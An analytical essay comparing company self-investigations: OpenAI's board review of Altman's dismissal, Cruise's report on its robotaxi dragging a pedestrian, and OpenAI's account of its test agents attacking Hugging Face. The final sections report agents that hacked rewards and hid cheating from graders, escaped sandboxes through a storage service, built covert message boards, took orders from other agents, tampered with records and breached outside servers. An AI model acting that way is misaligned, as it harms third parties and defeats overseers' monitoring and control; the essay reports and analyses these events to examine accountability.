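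The AI critic Gary Marcus argued in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that the reply missed the point, because the old board's stated complaint was about candour and it had never claimed to be acting on an immediate safety concern. He was right about the dismissal, although Toner's later complaint did concern safety processes. WilmerHale's finding was about the directors' motive, so it could not show whether Altman's statements to them were accurate. Readers would need the underlying evidence to judge that, but OpenAI was keeping it private while relying on the firm's conclusion.

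Musk's lawyers made a similar objection before his case went to trial. They asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to exclude the review, arguing among other things that OpenAI had selectively disclosed privileged material. She granted the request in part and denied it in part.

### What witnesses later said under oath

Musk's federal suit, also filed in 2024, accused OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit's mission. In July 2025 Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about the dismissal, according to MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025). Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever that October, and the trial opened in Oakland in April 2026. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that jurors took less than two hours on 18 May to side with OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late. The verdict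 therefore doesn't settle whether Altman misled his board.

The testimony strongly supports WilmerHale's finding that trust had broken down. In recorded video testimony, Toner said the directors acted on "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight, not on a single cause (Fortune, 2026). Murati, also in recorded testimony, said that Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite, and that he had at times deceived her (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Altman, however, told the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he had not been trying to deceive the board (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026).

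Sutskever's testimony supports the criticism of the board's procedure. In the portions published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he described a 52-page memo he had written for Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Murati. He had not spoken to several of the people whose experiences he described, because it "didn't occur" to him to do so.

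One passage in the memo alleged that Altman had lost his previous job at the start-up investor Y Combinator for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who was recounting a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, but he did not check it with Lightcap. The memo suggested that the directors talk to certain colleagues, but Sutskever did not know whether they did. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He also had not expected employees to feel strongly about the dismissal, which fits WilmerHale's finding that the directors failed to foresee the upheaval.

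Sutskever's testimony also explains why the directors gave Altman no chance to respond, a reason OpenAI had left out of the summary. He feared that if Altman learned of the discussions "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He sent the memo by a form of disappearing email because he worried about leaks. He had also written a memo criticising Brockman. His lawyers had a copy, but Musk's side had not received it by the day of the deposition.

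The directors made their decision in an "abridged timeframe", but one of them, Sutskever, testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that he had spent about a year collecting evidence. The deposition supports only the weaker claim that he had considered removal, since he rejected the word "planning" because removal had not seemed feasible before.

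The distrust was mutual. In October 2023 Toner published an article that, as Sutskever remembered it, praised OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. He recalled discussing with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported the idea. OpenAI's summary does not mention this episode, although it bears directly on how trust broke down. Altman came close to discussing it in a press call on 8 March 2024. The Verge reports that he apologised over his belief that a former director had been harming OpenAI, but would not go into detail.

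The finding about product safety is harder to reconcile with the later evidence. In one section of his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, an OpenAI lawyer, thought about the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed models before release. The dispute concerned GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever conceded that he did not know whether the model had gone through that review, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He had relied on Murati's account, and he said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

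IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* describes a separate allegation from The New Yorker's investigation. Ronan Farrow, one of the magazine's reporters, wrote that in late 2022 Altman told the board a safety panel had approved features of a forthcoming model. Toner asked for the paperwork and reportedly found that the panel had not approved the most controversial features.

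If these accounts are accurate, some of the directors' distrust came from what they had heard about safety checks. This counts against the broader claim Taylor and Summers drew from WilmerHale's finding, that no kind of AI safety concern had made it necessary to replace Altman. It doesn't contradict the finding as WilmerHale apparently worded it, because a director can doubt a chief executive's account of a safety review without believing the product is dangerous.

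According to ABC7 News, Sutskever valued his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. That gave him a reason to protect OpenAI, so his continued criticism of Altman is more credible than it would be from a rival. His admissions about the process helped the company but reflected badly on him. Jurors saw recorded excerpts of Murati's and McCauley's testimony that served each side's argument. The American Bazaar (2026) reported that OpenAI used both women's testimony to show that its leaders had believed massive outside investment was necessary.

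### The reforms

OpenAI announced several changes along with the summary. It elected three new directors, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo, who had experience of running or advising large organisations. The board adopted new governance guidelines, strengthened the conflict-of-interest policy, and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors. It also created more committees, including one on mission and strategy.

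Appointing new directors was a reasonable response to the former board's misjudgment of the effects of its decision. WilmerHale had faulted the former directors for acting without a full inquiry and without hearing from Altman, but OpenAI announced no rule requiring either step before a future dismissal. The new guidelines may contain one. OpenAI also did not say how directors would check what executives told them, which was what the dispute had been about.

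The hotline gave employees a way to raise concerns without going through Altman. That might have helped in 2023, when Sutskever was afraid even to let Altman know the directors were talking. It would have protected Murati less well, because screenshots of her conversations would have identified her. OpenAI also did not extend the hotline to former employees. In May 2024, Fortune (2024) described exit agreements that tied departing employees' equity to their silence, so some of the people best placed to speak about the company had a financial reason not to.

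The stronger conflict-of-interest policy is puzzling because the published findings don't mention conflicts of interest. In May 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman about the subject, citing news reports that the former board had wanted him to step down partly because it knew so little about his personal investments. The House committee understood that the new board had set up an audit committee to review potential conflicts involving directors and officers, including Altman, but noted that OpenAI had not disclosed any details.

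## The inquiry into Cruise's robotaxi crash

Six weeks before OpenAI published its short summary, Cruise released a 195-page report by a law firm, according to SFist's *Cruise Offers Mea Culpa in Form of Third Party Report* (2024). The report reproduced private messages between executives of Cruise, which General Motors (GM) controlled. Readers can use the messages to trace how the news that a Cruise car had dragged an injured woman along a street passed from the engineer who noticed it to the officials who heard about it late.

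Cruise had less choice than OpenAI about whether to publish. A judge at the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid driverless rides, had ordered the company to attach the report to a proposed settlement. Cruise (2024) filed the report on 25 January, with every page still marked privileged and confidential.

### The crash and the dispute

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman crossing a San Francisco street against the signal paused in the path of a Nissan. Its driver hit her without braking and fled. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second and then pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath.

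Cruise briefed several agencies the next day. On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permit, partly because of how Cruise had briefed it. The DMV said that Cruise's footage had ended at the car's first stop, that Cruise had not mentioned any further movement, and that the DMV had learned of the movement from another agency. Cruise insisted that it had played the full 45-second video.

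Jeff Bleich, Cruise's chief legal officer, suggested hiring an outside firm that day because "the word of Cruise employees won't be trusted". His messages appear in the software engineer Dan Luu's notes on the report. David Estrada, who ran government affairs, agreed, but he expected an inquiry to prove the DMV wrong and save Cruise's reputation. Both men had attended the disputed meeting, so they were also subjects of the inquiry they had supported.

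### Two inquiries

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel on 25 October to establish what its staff had told officials. The firm acted jointly for Cruise and GM and reported to their boards. It reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. It did not examine whether the cars were safe.

The engineering firm Exponent investigated the technical cause by inspecting the car, questioning Cruise's engineers and studying the car's recordings frame by frame. It found that the software had tracked both the woman and the Nissan before the first collision, but stopped tracking her steadily as she was thrown. Just before the Cruise car hit her, its laser sensors had only her raised leg in view, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore classified the collision as a side impact.

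Because of that error, the car tried to pull over out of traffic, which was its programmed response to this kind of side impact. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not classify the position as a stopping place. The car stopped only after one rear wheel had turned differently from the others for long enough to register as a malfunction. Exponent thought that a human driver would probably have hit the woman too, but that an attentive one would have noticed the impact and not driven on.

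Exponent relied on data from Cruise and read the company's own analysis of the cause. The two accounts agree, but two separate inquiries would have given stronger confirmation. Cruise also blacked out much of Exponent's report before releasing it. Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, complained that Cruise had concealed even the number of cameras on the car. He accepted that competitors might want such details but thought that hiding more looked bad for a company in Cruise's position. Luu notes that the redactions also cover data on the car's stopping distance, so readers can't check the calculations behind Exponent's view that the car may have been unable to avoid hitting the pedestrian.

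### Who knew about the dragging

A contractor Cruise sent to the scene seems to have been among the first to realize that the car had moved. He saw blood and skin two to three car lengths from where it finally stopped, and he took more than 100 photos and videos, which were in Cruise's incident database by 2:23 a.m. More than 100 employees opened the database from 5:11 a.m. on, but its records do not show who looked at the pictures.

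Cruise's executives were preoccupied with the press. Early news stories blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, wanted to show reporters only four seconds of video, in which the Nissan hit the woman. At 12:53 a.m. Cruise issued a press statement that did not mention the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that Vogt and the others who drafted the statement did not yet know about the dragging.

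At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, wrote in a chat channel with 77 employees that the car had driven another one or two car lengths after stopping. When a colleague asked whether the pedestrian had been under it at the time, Wood replied, "I believe so."

More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. crisis meeting where participants discussed the car's movement. During the meeting, Gil West, the chief operating officer, told six senior leaders, including Vogt, that the car had moved one or two car lengths. In Luu's transcription, Vogt replied by proposing to simulate what a Cruise car would have done in the Nissan's place. West had not mentioned that the woman was underneath, so this reply does not prove that Vogt understood what had happened to her. But senior leaders discussed the dragging at 6:45 a.m., and Vogt took part in deciding whether to correct the press statement,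 which they left unchanged.

Cruise's press staff kept telling reporters into the afternoon that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the pedestrian. That claim stayed in their talking points until 13 October, when a company lawyer objected to it.

### What Cruise told each agency

| Officials | What happened on 3 October | When Cruise disclosed the dragging |
|---|---|---|
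| Mayor's office | Cruise played the full video over a poor connection and did not mention the dragging | The office asked for nothing more after the meeting |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator | The video froze and went blank; Cruise did not mention the dragging | It sent the full video that afternoon and described the dragging in writing on 3 November |
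| DMV and California Highway Patrol | Cruise and the DMV disagree about which footage Cruise played; Cruise did not mention the dragging | It uploaded the full video on 13 October |
| City transport agency, police and fire department | The full video played properly and officials asked about the movement | It answered their questions in the meeting |
| CPUC | Cruise telephoned and did not mention the dragging; it says it offered the video, which the CPUC's analyst denies | It sent the video on 19 October, with a text that mentioned the pullover but not the dragging |

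Cruise's staff had prepared to discuss the dragging with NHTSA. According to notes from their planning meeting, deputy general counsel Alicia Fenrick called it the "biggest issue candidly" and said Cruise would need to explain why the car had moved. But the team planned to play the video and wait for questions. Wood was presenting from home on a bad connection. He apparently stopped the video after the first impact to answer questions and never restarted it, and nobody asked about the car's later movement.

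The DMV briefing an hour later is harder to reconstruct. Most of the Cruise participants who remembered the video thought Wood had played the full version, but one recalled, as the DMV did, that he had not. Cruise's security staff examined Wood's computer and found that he had the full video and had shared his screen for more than 20 minutes, but they could not tell which version he had shown. The meeting notes contain no record of connection trouble, but Wood apologised to a colleague for "the bandwidth issues" just after the meeting. This was three weeks before the suspension, so Cruise did not invent the problem later as an excuse. Quinn Emanuel judged that Wood had probably played the full video and that the officials had probably been unable to see the dragging.

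A poor connection explains why officials missed the dragging, but not why nobody at Cruise told them about it. In a message that Luu transcribes, Fenrick wrote after the DMV meeting that no regulator had "really clued in" to the car's movement. Other employees told Quinn Emanuel that a colleague was relieved the DMV hadn't asked. By early afternoon, engineers had shown Vogt and other leaders a chart of the car's path, so somebody could have phoned the DMV that day. Quinn Emanuel reached much the same view and called the argument over which video Cruise had played "beside the point".

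The meeting with city officials that afternoon supports Cruise's claim that it expected officials to learn what had happened from the video. This time the video worked, the officials noticed the car moving with the woman underneath, and Cruise's staff confirmed it. Two of the four Cruise employees present were seeing the full video for the first time, and one compared seeing the car set off again to a "jolt of lightning". But if the movement was that obvious, Cruise should have suspected that officials at other meetings who asked nothing about it had not seen it.

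Cruise's written reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging, which the internet connection cannot explain. The agency required a description of events before, during and after the crash. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first report. Luu's notes show that Fenrick approved it, hours after she had identified the dragging as the biggest issue. Andrew Rubenstein, a company lawyer who had also attended the NHTSA briefing, passed on small edits, such as changing "launching" to "deflecting", but nobody discussed adding the dragging.

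Some employees told Quinn Emanuel they had thought the report only needed to describe the collision. The firm found this hard to reconcile with the plain wording of the rule. After *Forbes* published a local politician's claim about the dragging, the paralegal filed a second report and wrote that there were no updates. Cruise included the dragging in the third report after GM urged it to.

### Missing witnesses

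Quinn Emanuel did not interview any of the officials whom Cruise had briefed, so it learned their side of the dispute mostly from formal orders and from Cruise's own notes and recollections. This is normal for an internal investigation, but it matters when the main question is what people outside the company saw. The firm was also still reviewing documents when it reported, and it warned that new facts could change its findings.

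Quinn Emanuel was also unable to interview some of Cruise's own people. The firm attributed this to personal circumstances and to the layoffs of 14 December 2023, when Cruise cut 24% of its workforce while the inquiry was still running. Four contractors who had been at the scene were not interviewed. The firm said some witnesses refused after losing their jobs and others did not reply.

Two remote operators were potentially more important. They worked in Arizona, where staff monitor the cars and receive the first report of any accident. A Cruise employee had interviewed the remote team on 10 and 12 October. According to the notes, one operator said that "you could see and hear the bumps", and another said that the car was already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel learned of the two operators only after the layoffs. One declined an interview and the other did not respond.

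Quinn Emanuel said it did not consider the missing interviews essential, given its other evidence. That is convincing for the morning of 3 October, because messages and meeting records show that more than 100 employees had received the information before the briefings, but less so for the night before. The firm found no conclusive evidence that any employee knew of the dragging that night, apart from the contractor's pictures. Yet two people it interviewed remembered dragging being discussed on the overnight crisis call, one of them before 4 a.m. Two others remembered hearing that night or early the next morning that the car had moved again, but the firm discounted their accounts as unverified.

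The remote operators could have helped to settle this. If either had told a supervisor what they saw, someone at Cruise knew that the claim of an immediate stop was false when the company first gave it to reporters. Quinn Emanuel criticised Cruise for not questioning the operators promptly and called them a valuable resource.

The layoffs were only one cause of the loss. The notes of the operators' accounts existed for two months before the cuts, and an earlier search would have given the lawyers time to call the operators. But Cruise could also have asked Quinn Emanuel whom it still needed to interview, and kept the remote team and the scene contractors on until those interviews were done. Because Cruise dismissed them first, the inquiry depended on the voluntary cooperation of people who now had a reason to refuse.

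Vogt resigned in November, less than four weeks after the inquiry began. Quinn Emanuel probably interviewed him. It does not say so directly, but it describes what he said he was thinking during a call to the DMV's director on 24 October, which he regarded as a "Hail Mary". For the meetings on the night of the crash and the next day, however, it relies largely on what others remembered him saying, and it gives no explanation from Vogt of why he left the press statement uncorrected. When the report came out, he did not answer a request for comment from Fortune (2024).

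GM is nearly absent from the report, although it was one of Quinn Emanuel's clients. Smith observed that the firm quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's, and gave no names or details for GM's intervention over the third NHTSA report. The firm wrote that Cruise largely operated independently, which may be true, but readers cannot tell when GM's executives learned of the dragging or whether they could have pressed for disclosure sooner.

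### The finding on intent and the later settlements

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It concluded that the evidence reviewed so far "does not establish" that Cruise's leaders or employees meant to mislead regulators. Its best argument was that Cruise sent the full video to NHTSA and showed it to city officials on the same day. A company trying to hide the dragging from the DMV would be unlikely to have shown the video to agencies that might pass it on, as one of them did.

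The argument is good evidence against a plan to deceive, but weaker evidence about what happened after the meetings. The firm acknowledged that two senior employees were relieved the DMV had not noticed the dragging, but answered that their relief did not show an intent to deceive "in the first instance". People can start with an honest plan and then decide to keep quiet once it has failed. Smith thought Cruise had plainly done this with the press and the public, and had at some point begun to mislead them intentionally. He thought the firm had gathered compelling evidence of this but understated it in its conclusions.

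Cruise later settled with three sets of authorities. In June 2024 the CPUC approved a penalty of $112,500 for Cruise's incomplete disclosure, up from the company's first offer of $75,000. In September Cruise agreed to a consent order, a binding settlement, with NHTSA. It paid $1.5 million for its incomplete crash reports and accepted closer supervision. Both penalties are consistent with Quinn Emanuel's findings, because a company can break a reporting rule through carelessness and the firm had also found that Cruise told these agencies too little.

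The criminal case is harder to reconcile with the firm's finding. Cruise was charged with giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). To resolve the charge in November 2024, the company admitted submitting the false report and agreed to a $500,000 fine. Prosecutors deferred the case under a three-year agreement (Claims Journal, 2024), and such charges are normally dropped if the company keeps to the terms. A federal agent quoted in Green's *Cruise admits to filing false report to sway federal probe* said the agreement held Cruise and its employees accountable for "their lack of candor".

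Part of the difference is that the charge concerned a written record, while Quinn Emanuel's argument about intent rested mainly on the video briefings. When Cruise announced the report, it described the finding as covering its "oral briefings on October 3". If the finding covered only those briefings, it is compatible with the charge. But the firm had worded its conclusion more broadly. It had also examined the written reports and attributed their omissions to misreading the rule and poor supervision. Cruise's admission contradicts that explanation.

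The law firm's finding and Cruise's admission also involved different tests. Quinn Emanuel decided disputed points on the weight of the evidence and said only that intent had not been established. The offence Cruise admitted covers intent to influence an investigation as well as intent to obstruct it, and under federal law a company can be guilty through a single employee who acts partly for its benefit. Companies also sometimes admit charges to avoid the risk of a trial. Still, Cruise had access to its own staff and files and made the admission against its own interest, so the admission is stronger evidence about the false record than a provisional finding by its own law firm. It does not show that the people who planned the video briefings meant to conceal anything.

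### Repairs

Cruise fixed the software before either inquiry had reported. It paused its driverless fleet in late October and on 2 November filed a recall of the driving systems in 950 vehicles. It said the new software would have kept the car stationary after the collision. Exponent's report of 12 December supported Cruise's diagnosis. The recall did not hinder the inquiry, because the crash recordings survived and Exponent could still inspect the car.

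Nine people left Cruise in December, including leaders from the legal, government affairs and safety teams. Vogt also left after the crash, as did the chief product officer and the head of communications. Cruise created the post of chief safety officer, filled it temporarily, and then appointed Steve Kenner, an experienced car safety executive, in February 2024. It also settled with the injured woman, reportedly for between $8 million and $12 million.

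Cruise accepted all of Quinn Emanuel's recommendations. The most specific was that a regulatory lawyer and either a safety chief or a senior engineer should approve every crash report, and that Cruise should amend reports as it learned more. Under this rule, an engineer would have reviewed the paralegal's draft before it went to NHTSA, although two lawyers who knew about the dragging had already seen that draft and left the dragging out. The firm also recommended a small crisis team with one person in charge, to replace an online "war room" that more than 200 people had joined and left. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had resumed driverless passenger service, so the new procedures were barely tested.

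## How AI companies investigated their own agents' break-ins

Cruise hired one firm to investigate what its car had done and another to investigate what its staff had known. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI published a long account of the agents' behaviour but said little about the people in charge of them. Its disclosure led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search its own test records, where it found break-ins it had missed for months.

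### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI agents can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests so that it could measure the models' full ability. The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without direct internet access. They installed software packages through Artifactory, a storage service on OpenAI's research network that did have internet access.

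Agents had been misusing Artifactory for about two months, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a missing file and left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for it. Others found the note and began leaving their own, which gave agents that were supposed to work separately a shared message board. By 26 May some had also found a way to reach the internet through Artifactory. They took administrator control of the service a month later, and on 4 July their heavy use of it caused an outage. OpenAI's staff rebuilt the service, which wiped the messages, and restarted the cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

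By the next day the agents were back on the internet and had built a new message board. An unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent carried out most of the attack that followed. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part. From 11 to 13 July the agents used leaked login details and previously unknown software flaws to run commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure, collected credentials for its internal services and downloaded four private code repositories.

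*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the agents had opened only five customer datasets, whose names suggested a connection to ExploitGym or a related benchmark.

### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face investigated first, after its automated detection system flagged the intrusion. The company had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) explains that staff first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. The staff then ran a freely downloadable model on their own machines. They worked out what the attacker had done, but not who it was or which AI model it had used. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement.

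OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its research network. By then, agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says these attacks were not part of the Hugging Face breach. About five and a half hours after the alert, staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs. OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face attack only because its agents did something else suspicious six days after that attack had ended.

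On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. When they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, they learned that it had already replaced two of them during its own response to the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs these events from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference.

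In its first announcement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That is true of the activity on its own network, but the announcement left out how much Hugging Face's records had helped connect that activity to the breach. OpenAI might well have made the connection anyway, since it had the stolen credentials and the breach was already public. Even so, Hugging Face had detected the attack days earlier, with much less information about the attacker.

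### The records behind the technical report

Outsiders soon asked for more detail. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, reported on 24 July that neither company had given the exact date of the attack. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, wanted far more detail, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had left, asked for a transcript. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had told journalists the day before that the company was still investigating. Hugging Face later published the dates in its own technical account, as Fortune (2026) noted on 29 July.

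OpenAI's technical report followed on 26 August. Its timeline, often exact to the minute, draws on alerts from OpenAI's security tools and logs of requests that agents had sent to outside websites. It also draws on Artifactory's storage, which OpenAI preserved when it took the service offline on 5 July, and on files that OpenAI recovered from the agents' outside storage account. Hugging Face's findings covered its side of the attack.

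The agents' transcripts were the most revealing records. Hugging Face could infer a motive only from what the attacker took, but OpenAI could read the reasoning the agents wrote before they acted. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post that accompanied the report, describes an agent that paused because it doubted it had permission to attack an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and continued, but a server log would have shown little more than a delay and then a command.

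OpenAI and METR both found that agents had sometimes tried to tamper with the record. OpenAI reported that the agents were hiding their cheating from the automated grader, and it saw little sign that they were trying to deceive human reviewers. It also reported that none of the tampering attempts it observed had changed the logs its graders and monitors saw.

OpenAI also reviewed the training of the models involved, using AI to search the reasoning in millions of past runs. It found one case in which an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent discovered a flaw in the test setup, copied the original and was rewarded for it, which made similar behaviour more likely. During one of the training runs that produced the research model, agents increasingly probed parts of the system that they had no legitimate reason to use. An inquiry limited to server logs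 from the July attack onward would have missed this history.

The rising trend makes training a plausible cause of the attack, but it doesn't show how large a part training played. OpenAI was right to say only that the rewards "may have contributed" to the behaviour. A firmer answer would require training a similar model without those rewards and giving it the same test, which would be expensive.

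### The causes OpenAI named

OpenAI identified four patterns in the agents' behaviour: they cheated to earn rewards (reward hacking), kept trying when a task seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another.

Of the benchmark's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that spent longer reasoning were also more likely to find the board and take part. The two effects are hard to separate because an agent works longer on a task it can't solve, but both suggest that a safe way to give up would have helped.

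OpenAI also blamed missing safeguards. It already used AI monitors to read the reasoning of many agents in training and most of its internal coding agents, but it had not run them on these tests. It estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate probably somewhat overstates how well the monitors work in general. OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve them at detecting this kind of behaviour, so a different attack would be a better test.

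OpenAI's later accounts gave a different motive for the agents' break-in than its first. On 21 July OpenAI wrote that the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. In the August post it said that most agents had already obtained the right answers by cheating. They had read that the published version of the benchmark also checks whether an agent found the answer in the intended way, so they kept attacking Hugging Face, hoping to get past the grader. OpenAI's own version made no such check, and the attacks did not raise their scores.

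The technical report, published the same day, still describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions. METR and Redwood Research told Fortune that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The difference matters for repairs because keeping the answers out of reach would discourage an agent that wanted to steal them, but would do little about one that already had the answer and wanted to hide how it got it.

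OpenAI also disclosed more about the models over time. On 28 July it stated that no model planned for release had helped to exploit Hugging Face. The August report is consistent with that, but adds that a different internal model took part in the attack on OpenAI's own network on 19 July. This model belonged to the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next flagship, though OpenAI had trained it differently in the final stages. Readers of the July statement could easily have concluded that the problem involved only an abandoned experiment and an existing product.

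### What OpenAI left out

Forlini pointed out in her August article that OpenAI's report omitted the agents' prompt. ExploitGym comes with standard prompts that companies can change, so readers cannot tell whether OpenAI had told the agents to stay within certain systems. OpenAI did not answer her question about this. She also found the report less technical than Hugging Face's, which contained code and evidence from its servers.

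Forlini also noted that the report left out the agents' messages that OpenAI's staff had shown at Black Hat. This is a fair comment on the report, but OpenAI quoted several messages and passages of reasoning in the accompanying post, including some unflattering to the company, such as an agent's remark that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". OpenAI was less open about what its employees had written.

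OpenAI named no employees in the report and rarely described anyone's role. It also included no separate statement from CrowdStrike, the security firm it credited with helping to validate key findings. OpenAI wrote that it had retained CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers, which can bring a contractor's work under legal privilege. Readers cannot tell from the published report whether CrowdStrike's conclusions differed from OpenAI's or, if they did, whether there was a good explanation.

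### The warnings inside the company

The report describes several occasions when staff noticed something was wrong. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and getting onto the internet without permission. OpenAI did not explain whom the team told or what happened next.

On 27 June a security tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and recognised that agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Eight days later, after the outage, responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of Artifactory. They repaired the service and removed the shared login that agents had exploited. The tests resumed within two days.

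Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI*, wrote that the incident response team was unaware of the message board in July. OpenAI made the narrower claim that the board's existence and the significance of the communication "were not apparent to leaders" responsible for detection and response. Other responders had identified the board on 27 June, so the company already had the information, but either it had not reached the people who needed it or they had not understood it.

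About a month after OpenAI's report, The New York Times reported further warnings in an article that DT Next republished. According to the newspaper, two employees had emailed top executives months before the attack because they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

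The Times saw messages in which the employees raised their concerns, which makes its account stronger than one based on memory alone. The article says the warnings were ignored, but "overruled" would be more accurate because the executives replied and gave a reason. It does not name those executives, date the emails or establish that the employees were writing about ExploitGym. The Times is also suing OpenAI over copyright, as it disclosed in the article.

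Still, OpenAI later confirmed that its monitors had not covered these tests, which closely matches the employees' complaint. If the Times is right, the company's leaders had heard about a gap of this kind before the break-ins.

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" and said OpenAI had slowed some development while it strengthened security in research and testing. The article does not quote him denying that the emails existed or that executives had answered as the employees described.

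Outside researchers also told the Times that OpenAI had not readily welcomed bad news. In July the security company Hacktron showed OpenAI a way into its systems. Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500. His defensive reply to outsiders is weak evidence of how executives treated their own staff, but it is consistent with the employees' account.

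### Whether a technical report can establish management's responsibility

Muncaster reports that Cris Thomas, of the software security company Semgrep, objected to the popular story of an AI that went rogue, pointing out that humans had designed the experiment, lowered the safeguards and decided to keep going after the warning signs. Schneier went further and asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the main American law against computer hacking. Both points depend on what particular people knew, and OpenAI's report contains little evidence about that.

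A technical report can establish part of management's responsibility by showing that a safeguard was missing and when the company first had reason to add it. OpenAI wrote that its monitoring had historically concentrated on internal coding rather than research workloads. Somebody set that priority, so the gap resulted from a decision, even if nobody thought the decision was risky.

But the report cannot show whether an executive understood the danger and accepted it or never heard about it, which would be different failures. To find out which happened, an investigator would need the late-May team's messages, the notes behind the on-call advice of 27 June, the approval to resume testing on 7 July and the emails that the Times saw. They would also need to interview the people who wrote and received them. Quinn Emanuel did this kind of work at Cruise, where Exponent's engineering report alone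 would not have shown what the company's lawyers knew.

OpenAI's report is also uneven in how it describes the few human decisions it covers. It attributes the decision to continue on 27 June to the on-call staff, and mentions the company's leaders mainly to say what they did not know. This may be accurate, but the Times article describes senior people making a decision about monitoring that the report does not mention. OpenAI did admit in the accompanying post that early signals "should have" prompted an earlier response, a clearer admission of fault than the report's "could have".

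Many engineering teams hold "blameless" post-mortems, in which they look for faulty systems instead of guilty individuals, because staff are more candid when they won't lose their jobs for being honest. Anthropic cited this tradition in its own disclosure. Candor is a good reason to leave out an on-call engineer who made a poor judgment at night, but a weaker reason to leave out executives who set the release schedule. A company can in any case describe who decided what by job title.

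OpenAI wrote that it was still reviewing how it had responded to the early signals, so a fuller account may follow. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the investigation, but it also oversees OpenAI's safety practices in normal times, so a complete inquiry would have to cover whether the committee's own oversight before July was adequate. The outside investigators looked mostly at 7 to 13 July, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, although OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs in May. The public account of those earlier weeks therefore relies almost entirely on OpenAI's own statements and the newspaper's sources.

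### Anthropic's search of old tests

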